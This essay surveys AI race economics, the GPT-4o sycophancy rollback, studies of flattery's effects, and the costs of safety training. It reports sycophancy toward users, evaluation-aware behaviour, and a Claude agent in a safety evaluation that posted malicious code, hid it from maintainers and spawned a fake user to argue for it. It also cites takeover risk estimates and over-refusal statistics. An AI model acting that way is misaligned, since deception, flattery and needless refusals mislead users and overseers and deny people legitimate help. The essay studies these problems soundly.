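If safety research moved at nine-tenths of top speed, the thresholds would fall to 1% and 2%. Companies would lose very little by waiting for it, so a smaller danger would be enough to make them wait. Spending on safety research can therefore make restraint easier as well as making AI safer.

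A greater danger slows this race, because a company that holds back can reduce it. But the companies have to hold back early. Once they are far ahead of safety research, waiting for it to catch up takes so long that the leader may prefer to keep its lead and accept the risk.

### Letting someone else go first

Competition can also make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two companies that can either release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. Releasing the system shows everyone whether it is safe, while private tests are less reliable. A company can withdraw an unsafe system, but only after it has done harm, and the company pays for part of that harm. The company that releases first gets a larger share of the market.

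Companies benefit from being first because early users supply data that improves the product, a better model helps its developers build the next one, and customers who have set up one assistant don't want to start again with another. If the advantage is large enough, two competing companies will both release early, even though they would make more money between them by waiting. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because if one company's system proves safe, its rival's probably will too, and each company wants to have released first. In some cases, each would wait if it expected the other to wait, and rushes only because it fears missing out.

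But if the technologies are similar, a company can also learn whether its own system is safe by watching its rival's launch. When private tests are poor, each company would like the other to take the risk of launching first. An early loss can be worth accepting for what it reveals, as with the AI tutor in Gans's example, but a company has little reason to accept one if it can learn the same thing from a rival's launch.

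As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the problem changes from companies releasing it too early to too few releasing it. At still higher risk, no company would release it even if they all worked together. A rule against early release would therefore help when companies are rushing, but do harm when each is waiting for the other.

Choi and colleagues also conclude that a company with no competitors releases at the right time when the share of the harm it pays for equals the share of the benefit it keeps as profit. A company that keeps a fifth of the benefit should pay for a fifth of the harm, and making it pay for everything would make it too cautious. The tutor company kept the whole benefit, so it should have paid for all the harm. With a competitor, even the right liability may not be enough, because the company still wants to release first. Choi and colleagues think this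 can justify direct regulation of risky releases, such as the European Union's AI Act.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition might speed up the most dangerous stage of AI development. This "takeoff period" begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's model, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Going faster leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at one company destroys all three. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value.

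Gan calculates how much an extra month must reduce the danger before a company will accept the delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small. If a common rule slows all three companies together, the month costs them only the usual discount for getting their money later, which Gan assumes is 0.25%. They should accept the delay if it reduces the danger by at least that much.

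A company deciding alone bears the whole cost of its delay but only a third of the danger it adds, so it needs a reduction of 0.75%. It also worries about losing the prize, which raises the figure to about 8.3%:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value, and *κ* measures how much a head start helps. At this value of *κ*, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. The results are:

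| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that can add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

With two companies instead of three, the racing takeoff lasts about 28 months and the risk is 53%. With four, it lasts under 15 months and the risk is 81%.

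The prize and the shared harm make each other's effects worse, as they did for the tutor. Companies spend 50% of their computing power on research only when both problems are present. If each company bore all the danger it added but still competed for the prize, it would spend only 3.1%.

These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% are again the AI Futures Project's judgments. He assumed the size of the prize and the 50% research share, then chose the value of *κ* that would make racing companies spend that much. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to attract companies for them to race this hard, but it can't show that they do.

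Gan also assumes that companies gain nothing from serving customers during the takeoff, and he doesn't count what customers lose by waiting 51 months longer for better AI. The break-even formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much the wait matters. If 50 years of benefits are at stake, a 51-month delay has to lower the risk by 8.5 percentage points to break even, and the common rule lowers it by 69. When Gan sets the racing risk at 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and his formula gives a takeoff of roughly 48 months. The resulting delay has to lower the risk by 5 points to break even, and the rule lowers it by 21.

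The case for a common rule therefore holds despite the missing customers if the risk is anywhere in this range, but it is harder to make if the risk is much lower. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, although the researchers weren't asked about a full-speed takeoff. Below about 12%, no value of *κ* fits his assumptions, because companies would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a prize for speed. Delay costs them money, and most of the danger falls on others.

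Leaving customers out of the model is a bigger problem for Gan's results on safety spending. In the model, if every company raises safety spending from 5% to 25% of its computing power, they also raise research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. With a common rule on research as well, the risk falls to 4%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, won't slow the race. But a company that spends 25% of its computing power on safety and 75% on research has none left to serve customers. Real companies need the revenue, so they probably couldn't offset extra safety spending with so much extra research.

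### Whether one company's restraint makes its rivals slow down

A company that wants to be careful has to guess how its competitors will respond. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down if one company can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, and this can leave all of them better off. Gan finds that restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule:

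| Research share of the restrained company | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one company is restrained | Risk if all are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow down only a little. Under Gan's formula for total risk, the restrained company's near-halt would have lowered the risk to about 61% even if the rivals had ignored it. Their response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points by which the risk falls.

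Rivals can also speed up when one company drops back. They become more likely to win the prize, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for care. But in a field of three or more, they also get closer to an even chance of winning, where a little extra speed makes the most difference. If the restraint is slight, two-company races always slow down. With three companies, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would have without it, and with four, it must be worth more than eight times as much. Otherwise the rivals speed up.

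Liability affects whether one tutor company will follow the other's lead in checking. If one publicly commits to checking, the other can check too and earn 3, or rush and take the whole market. Rushing earns it 2 if it bears all the harm and 5.2 if it bears a fifth, so it will check only if it bears more than three-quarters of the harm.

A company's decision to slow down also depends on what it expects its rival to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of risk, a company that is slightly ahead can slow to the pace of safety research and let its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down as well, both are permanently safe and better off. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader has given up its advantage for a brief period of safety, and in one of their examples it ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Anthropic's revised promise to delay a dangerous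 model lapses once rivals catch up, so it gives them no reason to expect restraint on both sides.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies a similar argument to countries. People who favour a national race tend to see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best whatever the opponent does. But according to the paper, racing makes the opponent more likely to race, so a country that speeds up in self-defence may create the threat it feared.

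Together, the models support a limited version of the claim that restraint spreads. It is most likely to spread when there are few competitors, each would suffer badly from a disaster, and each can see what the others are doing. A company that restrains itself should expect to lose business without changing much if it is one of four or five competitors and would bear little of the harm from a disaster.

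Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing about rivals made the race more dangerous because their teams choose a safety level once and can use information only to decide whether to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can also react to what they see. If one starts racing, the other can punish it by racing too, and this threat keeps both slow. A company that can hide a new model for a while can build a lead before anyone notices. In the middle range of risk, restraint lasts only if rivals find out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

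Gan considers a more drastic kind of openness, in which every company publishes its capability research immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each company's research adds to a danger they all share equally, so they slow to the same pace as under the common rule. He admits that real companies publish late and withhold some findings, and that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

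### What a common rule can and can't fix

If a law required both tutor companies to check, each would earn 3, more than the 2.6 they get in the race when they bear a fifth of the harm. Pupils would get 6 instead of 2. Companies could therefore support such a law out of self-interest.

Companies bound by the same limits would still be tempted to break them. The limits leave competitors in the same order as before, so a company that secretly speeds up gains as much ground as it would have without them. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can move to another country, and that regulators may know too little about the technology to write good rules.

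Agreements between competitors can also harm everyone else. Askell and colleagues point out that companies in a price war would all be better off if they cooperated, and that antitrust law exists partly to stop them, because customers benefit from the lower prices. A rule that restrains spending on speed may be worth having, but companies may try to present an agreement to keep prices high as that kind of rule.

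A rule that binds every company also makes a regulator's mistakes more harmful. If one company's own reviewers wrongly reject a good tutor, pupils may still be able to use the rival's, but they get no tutor at all if the same mistaken review binds every company.

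## Whether feedback measures what people need or only what pleases them

Developers and regulators would make fewer mistakes if they knew what a product does for the people who use it. They collect ratings, choices between answers, usage figures and interviews as evidence of what people need, but they seldom measure the product's effects on people directly.

Suppose Ruth argues with her sister about who should look after their mother. She asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to hang up on her sister. She was, and she needs to make peace with her, but the chatbot says she was right to stand up for herself.

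When Ruth gives an AI's advice a thumbs-up, her rating records how she feels as she reads it. Ratings work well for things she can check immediately, such as whether a spreadsheet formula runs. But she won't know for weeks whether the advice was any good, and by then nobody will be asking her to rate it.

A rater's choice between two answers shows which one she prefers, even if she can't explain why. But she may pick the one that takes her side, and both answers may be bad.

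Usage figures show how often Ruth comes back. People tend to abandon tools that don't work, so frequent use is some evidence of value. But Ruth may be coming back every evening because she and her sister still aren't speaking.

An *interview* lets her explain herself. She might even say she wishes the chatbot had asked for her sister's side of the story. But she can only report what she has noticed, and she may want to look sensible in front of the interviewer.

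None of these methods collects anything from the sister.

Chatbots tend to take the user's side, which researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or asking whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot will probably say yes to either question, partly because its developers trained it on human feedback.

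### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The company explained what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, three days later, gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

In training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals, including whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, the company added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

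The automated tests generally looked good. The company then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and didn't identify flattery as the problem. None of the release tests measured flattery, even though the Model Spec discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

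OpenAI relied on good test results over the testers' vague unease and released the update on 24 and 25 April, when around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new model praised people too much, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

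The user trial didn't reveal the flattery because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal, and a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them. The expert testers came closest to catching the problem before release, but they could only advise. Carey's objection to the off-switch game would support letting such testers block a release.

User feedback helped cause the problem and then helped reveal it. The first account thanks people who had "spoken up". In a written complaint, users can explain what is wrong with an answer, which they can't do with a thumbs-up.

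Testers may often feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and neither account gives a figure for how often this happens, so it doesn't follow that a company should hold back a model whenever a tester feels uneasy. OpenAI nevertheless promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let users choose between several personalities.

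OpenAI noticed the error in two days and reversed it in one more, which gives some support to correcting mistakes rather than preventing them. But this flattery was unusually blatant. Milder flattery may last much longer if the people receiving it think they are getting good advice.

### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models of GPT-4o's generation and found that, on average, they approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time, although other members had decided that every writer was in the wrong.

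Those models are now old, so the figures may not describe current ones. The researchers' three experiments on the effects of flattery, with 2,405 Americans, should date more slowly. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel that the forum had judged to be their fault, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. The percentages compare the average ratings of people who received approval with those of people who received disapproval:

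| Experiment | Participants | Felt more in the right | Less willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Live chat about the participant's own quarrel | 800 | 25% | 10% |

Participants also rated the flattering replies as 9% to 15% better and said they were more likely to return for advice. Some described the chatbot as "objective" or "honest" when it had merely repeated their view. People who were told that the reply came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

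These experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't separate the effects of flattery and criticism. In the live chats, no forum had judged the quarrels, and some participants may have been right to keep their position.

Flattery has a similar effect on political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made their views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that argued back had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but they thought the one that argued back was highly biased.

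In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison, between a flattering chatbot and a neutral one. They ran five studies with 3,075 people in all. In the longest, 1,364 Americans either had no chatbot or discussed personal problems with one 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose problems where agreement could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship.

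After three weeks, people with the flattering chatbot were almost as inclined to take a problem to it as to their friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. But they spent just as much time with other people, and the researchers found no significant effect on how understood they felt by others or on their willingness to admit that they might be wrong.

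In another of the studies, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots and chose which they would most like to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot, and the rest chose the neutral or challenging one. Those who chose the flattering chatbot tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This counts against OpenAI's plan to offer a choice of personalities as a way to reduce flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues think developers will mostly have to change the models themselves.

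OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has better support. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that try to befriend people, which is related to flattery but not the same. They adjusted a model's internal workings to make it friendlier or colder, and 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

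People never found the friendly versions more helpful than the cold ones, but at first they found them 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Ratings from a single conversation, which developers typically use for training, therefore exaggerate how much people will like a friendly chatbot in the long run.

A developer that looked only at whether people came back could be misled for longer into thinking it was doing well. As people's enjoyment of the friendly versions declined, their attachment grew. They were sadder when conversations ended, and more of them intended to look for AI companionship in the future. Four weeks of conversation had no measurable benefit for their mental health or social lives.

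### Eighty thousand interviews

Interviews are slow and expensive, so developers have usually relied on clicks. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) describes an attempt to interview people on a much larger scale. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, which asked some fixed questions and then followed up on the answers. In total, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

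Claude then sorted the answers. It gave each person one main want but as many worries as they had mentioned, so the two halves of this table are not comparable:

| Main want | Share | Worry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing better, more meaningful work | 18.8% | AI that is unreliable | 26.7% |
| Personal growth and well-being | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Help with organising life | 13.5% | Losing control over decisions | 21.9% |
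| More free time | 11.1% | Losing the ability to think for oneself | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Lack of laws and accountability | 14.7% |

Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer followed up by asking what they hoped to gain from it, they talked about their families. An office worker in Colombia said that AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. Usage figures would have recorded this as less time spent working, if they recorded it at all.

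Interviews can also reveal regrets. During a difficult time in a friendship, one South Korean user confided in Claude instead of the friend, and lost the friend. "It was a stupid choice," the user said. Claude had understood the user well, so the user may have rated the conversations highly at the time.

Everyone in the sample already used Claude, and people who had tried it and given up were unlikely to reply. The interviewer asked about hopes first, then about developments that would conflict with those hopes, which Anthropic acknowledges may have shaped the answers. People may also be more polite about AI when an AI is interviewing them on behalf of the company that made it. Although 81% said that AI had taken a step towards what they wanted, the interviews couldn't establish whether their lives were better. Anthropic planned a further study to examine that over time.

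To reach people who don't use AI, Anthropic commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and 64% were worried about job losses. The share worried about job losses is far higher than in the interviews, but the survey gave people a list of 20 possible harms, and selecting a worry from a list is easier than thinking of one unprompted.

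The survey also asked whom people trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used:

| Institution | Trusted by |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

Even so, 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. People seem to want someone to oversee AI companies but to have little confidence in anyone who could do it. Daily users supported government involvement just as strongly, though one might expect them to see less need for oversight. Anthropic published these results even though they are unflattering to AI companies, which makes it less likely that it shaped them to its advantage.

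### Satisfying preferences and judging needs

Ruth wanted to hear that she was right, so in one sense the chatbot gave her what she wanted. There is a serious argument for building AI systems that satisfy people's preferences. Ruth knows more about her life than any company does, and a developer that ignores her preferences has to rely on someone else's opinion of what is good for her.

People who defend this aim, such as Stuart Russell, want a machine to satisfy Ruth's preferences about how her whole life goes rather than her every passing wish. Those preferences are closer to what Gabriel calls informed preferences. Ruth would presumably rather have a sister than an evening of agreement. On this view, the thumbs-up measured her preferences badly, and a developer should look for a better measure.

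Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that better measurement won't be enough. People work out what they prefer from their values and reasons, and some values don't fit on a single scale, so people don't already have a complete ranking of possible outcomes for a machine to discover.

Suppose Ruth can't decide between a job abroad and staying near her mother, and an extra £100 in salary wouldn't settle the matter. She doesn't think either option is better, but she doesn't think they are equal either, because then the £100 would decide it. A system that gives each option a single score has to treat her as if she had made up her mind or didn't care which she chose. It might do better to help her think about what each choice would mean.

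Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject adding up everyone's preferences and maximising the total. They propose that an AI system follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. People already judge teachers this way. A teacher who gives every essay full marks may be popular, but she isn't doing her job. Similarly, people might agree that an assistant giving advice about a quarrel should ask what the other person would say. This would give some protection to Ruth's sister, who never rated anything.

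This explains what is wrong with flattery better than the preference view does, because flattery would still be bad advice even if Ruth never regretted it. But somebody has to write the standards, and people who disagree about what is good for Ruth may also disagree about what makes a good assistant. At present, the company that sells the assistant usually decides. Public votes on a model's rules, as in Collective Constitutional AI, are one way to share that power.

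When overseers judge what people need, critics can accuse them of paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good. In the 81,000 interviews, 11.7% of people worried that AI was too restricted, for example because it filtered content paternalistically or blocked legitimate uses, and 10.8% worried that it was too agreeable. A developer could help both groups by making a model that refuses fewer requests and gives less praise.

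John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is a reason to argue with him, but not to force him. By this standard, a chatbot that tells Ruth that her sister has a point isn't being paternalistic, because Ruth can ignore it. The charge of paternalism is more serious if a company refuses to let its chatbot discuss family quarrels, and more serious still if a law stops every company from offering a flattering chatbot, because Ruth then can't go elsewhere. Mill did allow force to prevent harm to others, but that exception is hard to apply to one unkind phone call.

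Developers could avoid some of this conflict by asking people how they want to be treated before they are upset. Ruth may well say in advance that she wants an honest opinion, as the people who worried about sycophancy did, and then resent getting one during a quarrel. A chatbot that stays honest with her is following one of her own preferences. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether warnings or a prompt to reflect would change people's choices, although they doubt these will be enough.

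Someone still has to decide what to do about people who want flattery even after thinking it over. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before release, because companies have little reason to discourage behaviour that brings users back. Such tests seem a reasonable way to inform people and catch extreme cases like the GPT-4o update. A ban on mild flattery would be much harder to justify because the effects found so far are small. It is also hard to argue that AI companies should decide alone when only 15% of Americans trust them to make such decisions.

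### Training for a high score

Paul Christiano, who helped develop preference training at OpenAI, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He thinks the chance is roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) summarises the two researchers' concern that training a model on ratings rewards it for scoring well, whether or not it helps anyone, and that more capable models find more ways to score well without doing what people intended. Hinton said that producing "answers that humans like" doesn't ensure that a system is pursuing the right goals.

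Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation of Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute. To complete a task, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it tried to hide what it had done. It also created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable.

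Ruth's chatbot earned a high rating by telling her what she wanted to hear. The Claude agent tried to win approval by deceiving the people whose approval it needed. Both cases show why a person's approval can be a poor measure of whether a system has done its job, but the second is much more dangerous because deception can fool even a person who reads carefully and wants the truth.

Hands-on testing, which came closest to catching the GPT-4o problem, may also become less reliable. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that models can detect when they are being tested and already adjust to their predictions of what the evaluator wants. An expert might talk to such a model for a week and notice nothing off.

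None of this establishes the odds of a takeover. Christiano's coin flip is a personal judgment, and cheating on a task takes far less capability than overpowering a government. The evidence that models learn to please their graders is much stronger than the evidence for any particular date. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks that after that no single current approach offers better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

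## What safety training and testing cost the developer

Building better graders takes staff time and computing power, and a model trained to score well with them may solve fewer problems than before or refuse harmless requests. The developer may also have to delay the model's release or withhold its strongest abilities from most customers. A method that reduces one of these problems often makes another worse.

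### The score before and the score after

In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model, which was trained on human judgments and had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The training had helped users more than making the model over a hundred times larger.

The same training lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public language tests. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reports that OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by mixing in some of the model's original kind of training. Yuntao Bai and co-authors at Anthropic found that the effect depended on model size. On tests without worked examples, training on human feedback lowered the scores of models below about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion.

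Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as a difference between two scores:

tax = score before safety training − score after

A model that falls from 70% to 66% pays a tax of 4 points, and one that rises from 70% to 72% pays −2. The definition counts only what the tests cover, so InstructGPT paid a tax on some tests even though people liked it better. The size of the tax also depends heavily on the test, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues found when they gave safety training to Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

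| Test | Before | After ordinary safety training | After adjusted safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongReject) | 56.6% | 99.9% | 94.5% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 67.3% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.1% | 69.0% | 70.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 22.9% | 26.9% | 28.0% |

Ordinary safety training cost the model 24 points on following instructions, 2 on general knowledge and −4 on science.

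The last column shows the effect of a simple correction. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. Suppose one step would change two parameters, the first by 3 and the second by 4, and only the first affects general ability. The correction leaves the first parameter unchanged and still changes the second by 4. In a real model, the researchers use a few hundred ordinary examples to estimate which combinations of parameters matter for general ability, and they update the estimate as training goes on.

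In one comparison, the correction lengthened safety training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. The older remedy of mixing in general examples took just over four hours.

### Reasoning models

The largest losses appear in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, gave safety training to one with 7 billion parameters. It had averaged 57.8% on four tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, and 38.3% on three safety tests. They tried three sets of training examples:

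| Training examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, reworded | Safety, original wording | Safety, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, direct refusals | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| Reasoning from a written policy | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| Step-by-step assessment of harm | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With the direct refusals, the model's score on one set of mathematics problems fell from 81.4% to 10.2%. Xie and colleagues suspected that the wording caused the drop, because other models or people had written the examples and the model was learning to imitate their style. They asked the model to put each example into its own words, threw out versions that rambled or commented on the task, and trained it again. This cut the loss from about 39 points to 9.

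A loss of 9 points is still large. The model trained on assessments of harm is also less safe than its scores on the other three safety tests suggest. On a fourth test, it still gave harmful answers 40% of the time, down from 55% before training.

Other methods have almost eliminated the loss. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models on safety and general problems together, and corrected a safety step only when it would have hurt reasoning. Average scores on mathematics, coding and knowledge rose by 1.5 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell by 0.7 for one with 7 billion, and rose by 0.5 for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score more than doubled, from 44% to 93%.

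Developers can also start safety training earlier, during pretraining. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text. They gave the models a choice between a good action and a bad one in thousands of imagined situations. Models trained with the extra documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for models trained without them. In situations the documents hadn't covered, the rates were 6% and 40%.

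Average scores on seven common ability tests fell by at most 4 points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of this initial training produced most of the benefit, so a developer can try the method without restarting training. But these results don't show that the models would behave well during a long task, which is much harder than choosing the better of two written options.

### Refusing harmless requests

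The method that preserved reasoning so well made false refusals more common. Before safety training, Sun, Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Afterwards it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training brought this down to 22.3%, but lowered the model's safety score by about 3 points. The test requests were chosen to provoke false refusals, so the rate in everyday use should be much lower.

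In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) compared 26 models' answers to 864 opinion-survey questions with those of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of sensitive questions, on subjects such as gender equality and religious tolerance, and 12.4% of benign ones, such as how important family is.

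The models often seemed to have a reasonable answer available when they refused to give one. Researchers can read the probability a model assigns to each possible reply, even when it refuses. On sensitive questions, the answers inferred from these probabilities matched the surveys slightly better than the answers the models gave freely. In one family of models, refusals of sensitive questions nearly quadrupled over successive stages of training, while the accuracy of the answers barely changed.

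Some of these refusals are defensible. If someone asks a chatbot how important family is in its life, "As an AI, I don't have one" is a good reply, but the study counts it as a refusal. But refusing to say how an average Algerian would answer protects nobody, and it withholds information that a charity worker or journalist could use.

### Whether small models are a guide to large ones

Most of these experiments use models far smaller than commercial models. Outsiders can rarely run the experiments on those, because companies don't usually release the versions from before safety training.

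Larger models may lose less. Bai and co-authors found a gain in their larger models. Sun, Liu and colleagues also applied their method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and its general-knowledge score fell only from 86.6% to 85.3%. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a study in which 29 of 60 widely used tests no longer separated the best models well, so a difference of a point or two may mean little.

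Training method seems to affect refusals more than model size does. Zahraei and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's size and how much more often it refused sensitive questions than benign ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused both kinds at almost the same rate and gave the most accurate answers on sensitive subjects. A developer with enough skill and money can apparently prevent much of this gap.

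But the computing power needed to correct a model may grow with its size, and at different rates for different faults. Canale measured how much it took to correct faults in open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. For a model ten times larger, correcting false answers took about the same amount, and correcting a stated willingness to take risky actions took about three times as much, so both grew more slowly than model size. Correcting flattery took an estimated nearly eight times as much, but that estimate is too uncertain to show whether it also grew more slowly.

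Canale also proves that a developer who tests only small models can underestimate the effort larger ones will need, if the total is the sum of the effort spent on several faults, each growing at a different steady rate. Suppose one fault takes 10 × √*N* hours to correct in a model of size *N*, and another takes 0.1 × *N*^1.5. Going from size 1 to size 10 multiplies the total by 3.4, mostly because of the first fault. Going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by 17, because the second fault grows faster and now accounts for most of the total.

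Safety training seems likely to lower the scores of today's leading models by a few points at most on most tests. The evidence is much weaker for faults that appear only in very capable models.

### Mythos, Fable and restricted access

Safety concerns also restricted and delayed access to Anthropic's models in 2026. In April, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend computer systems or run important software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Everyone else waited about two months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had made wider access depend on building good enough safeguards.

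On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

This arrangement leaves the model's own abilities intact. Anthropic said that in more than 95% of sessions nothing was diverted, and Fable performed as well as the restricted version, Mythos 5. But outside testers found very different rates depending on what they asked. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, collects results from the testing firms Artificial Analysis and Vals AI and from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks:

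| What was measured | Share diverted or refused |
|---|---|
| All sessions, according to Anthropic | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's main set of tasks | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Vals AI also scored Fable with every refusal counted as a failure. Fable's overall score barely changed, from 75.1% to 74.9%, but its score on graduate-level science fell from 93.2% to 55.6%. If 3% of a company's customers are biologists and its safeguards divert all of their requests, the average will still look excellent even though the product is wrong for the biologists.

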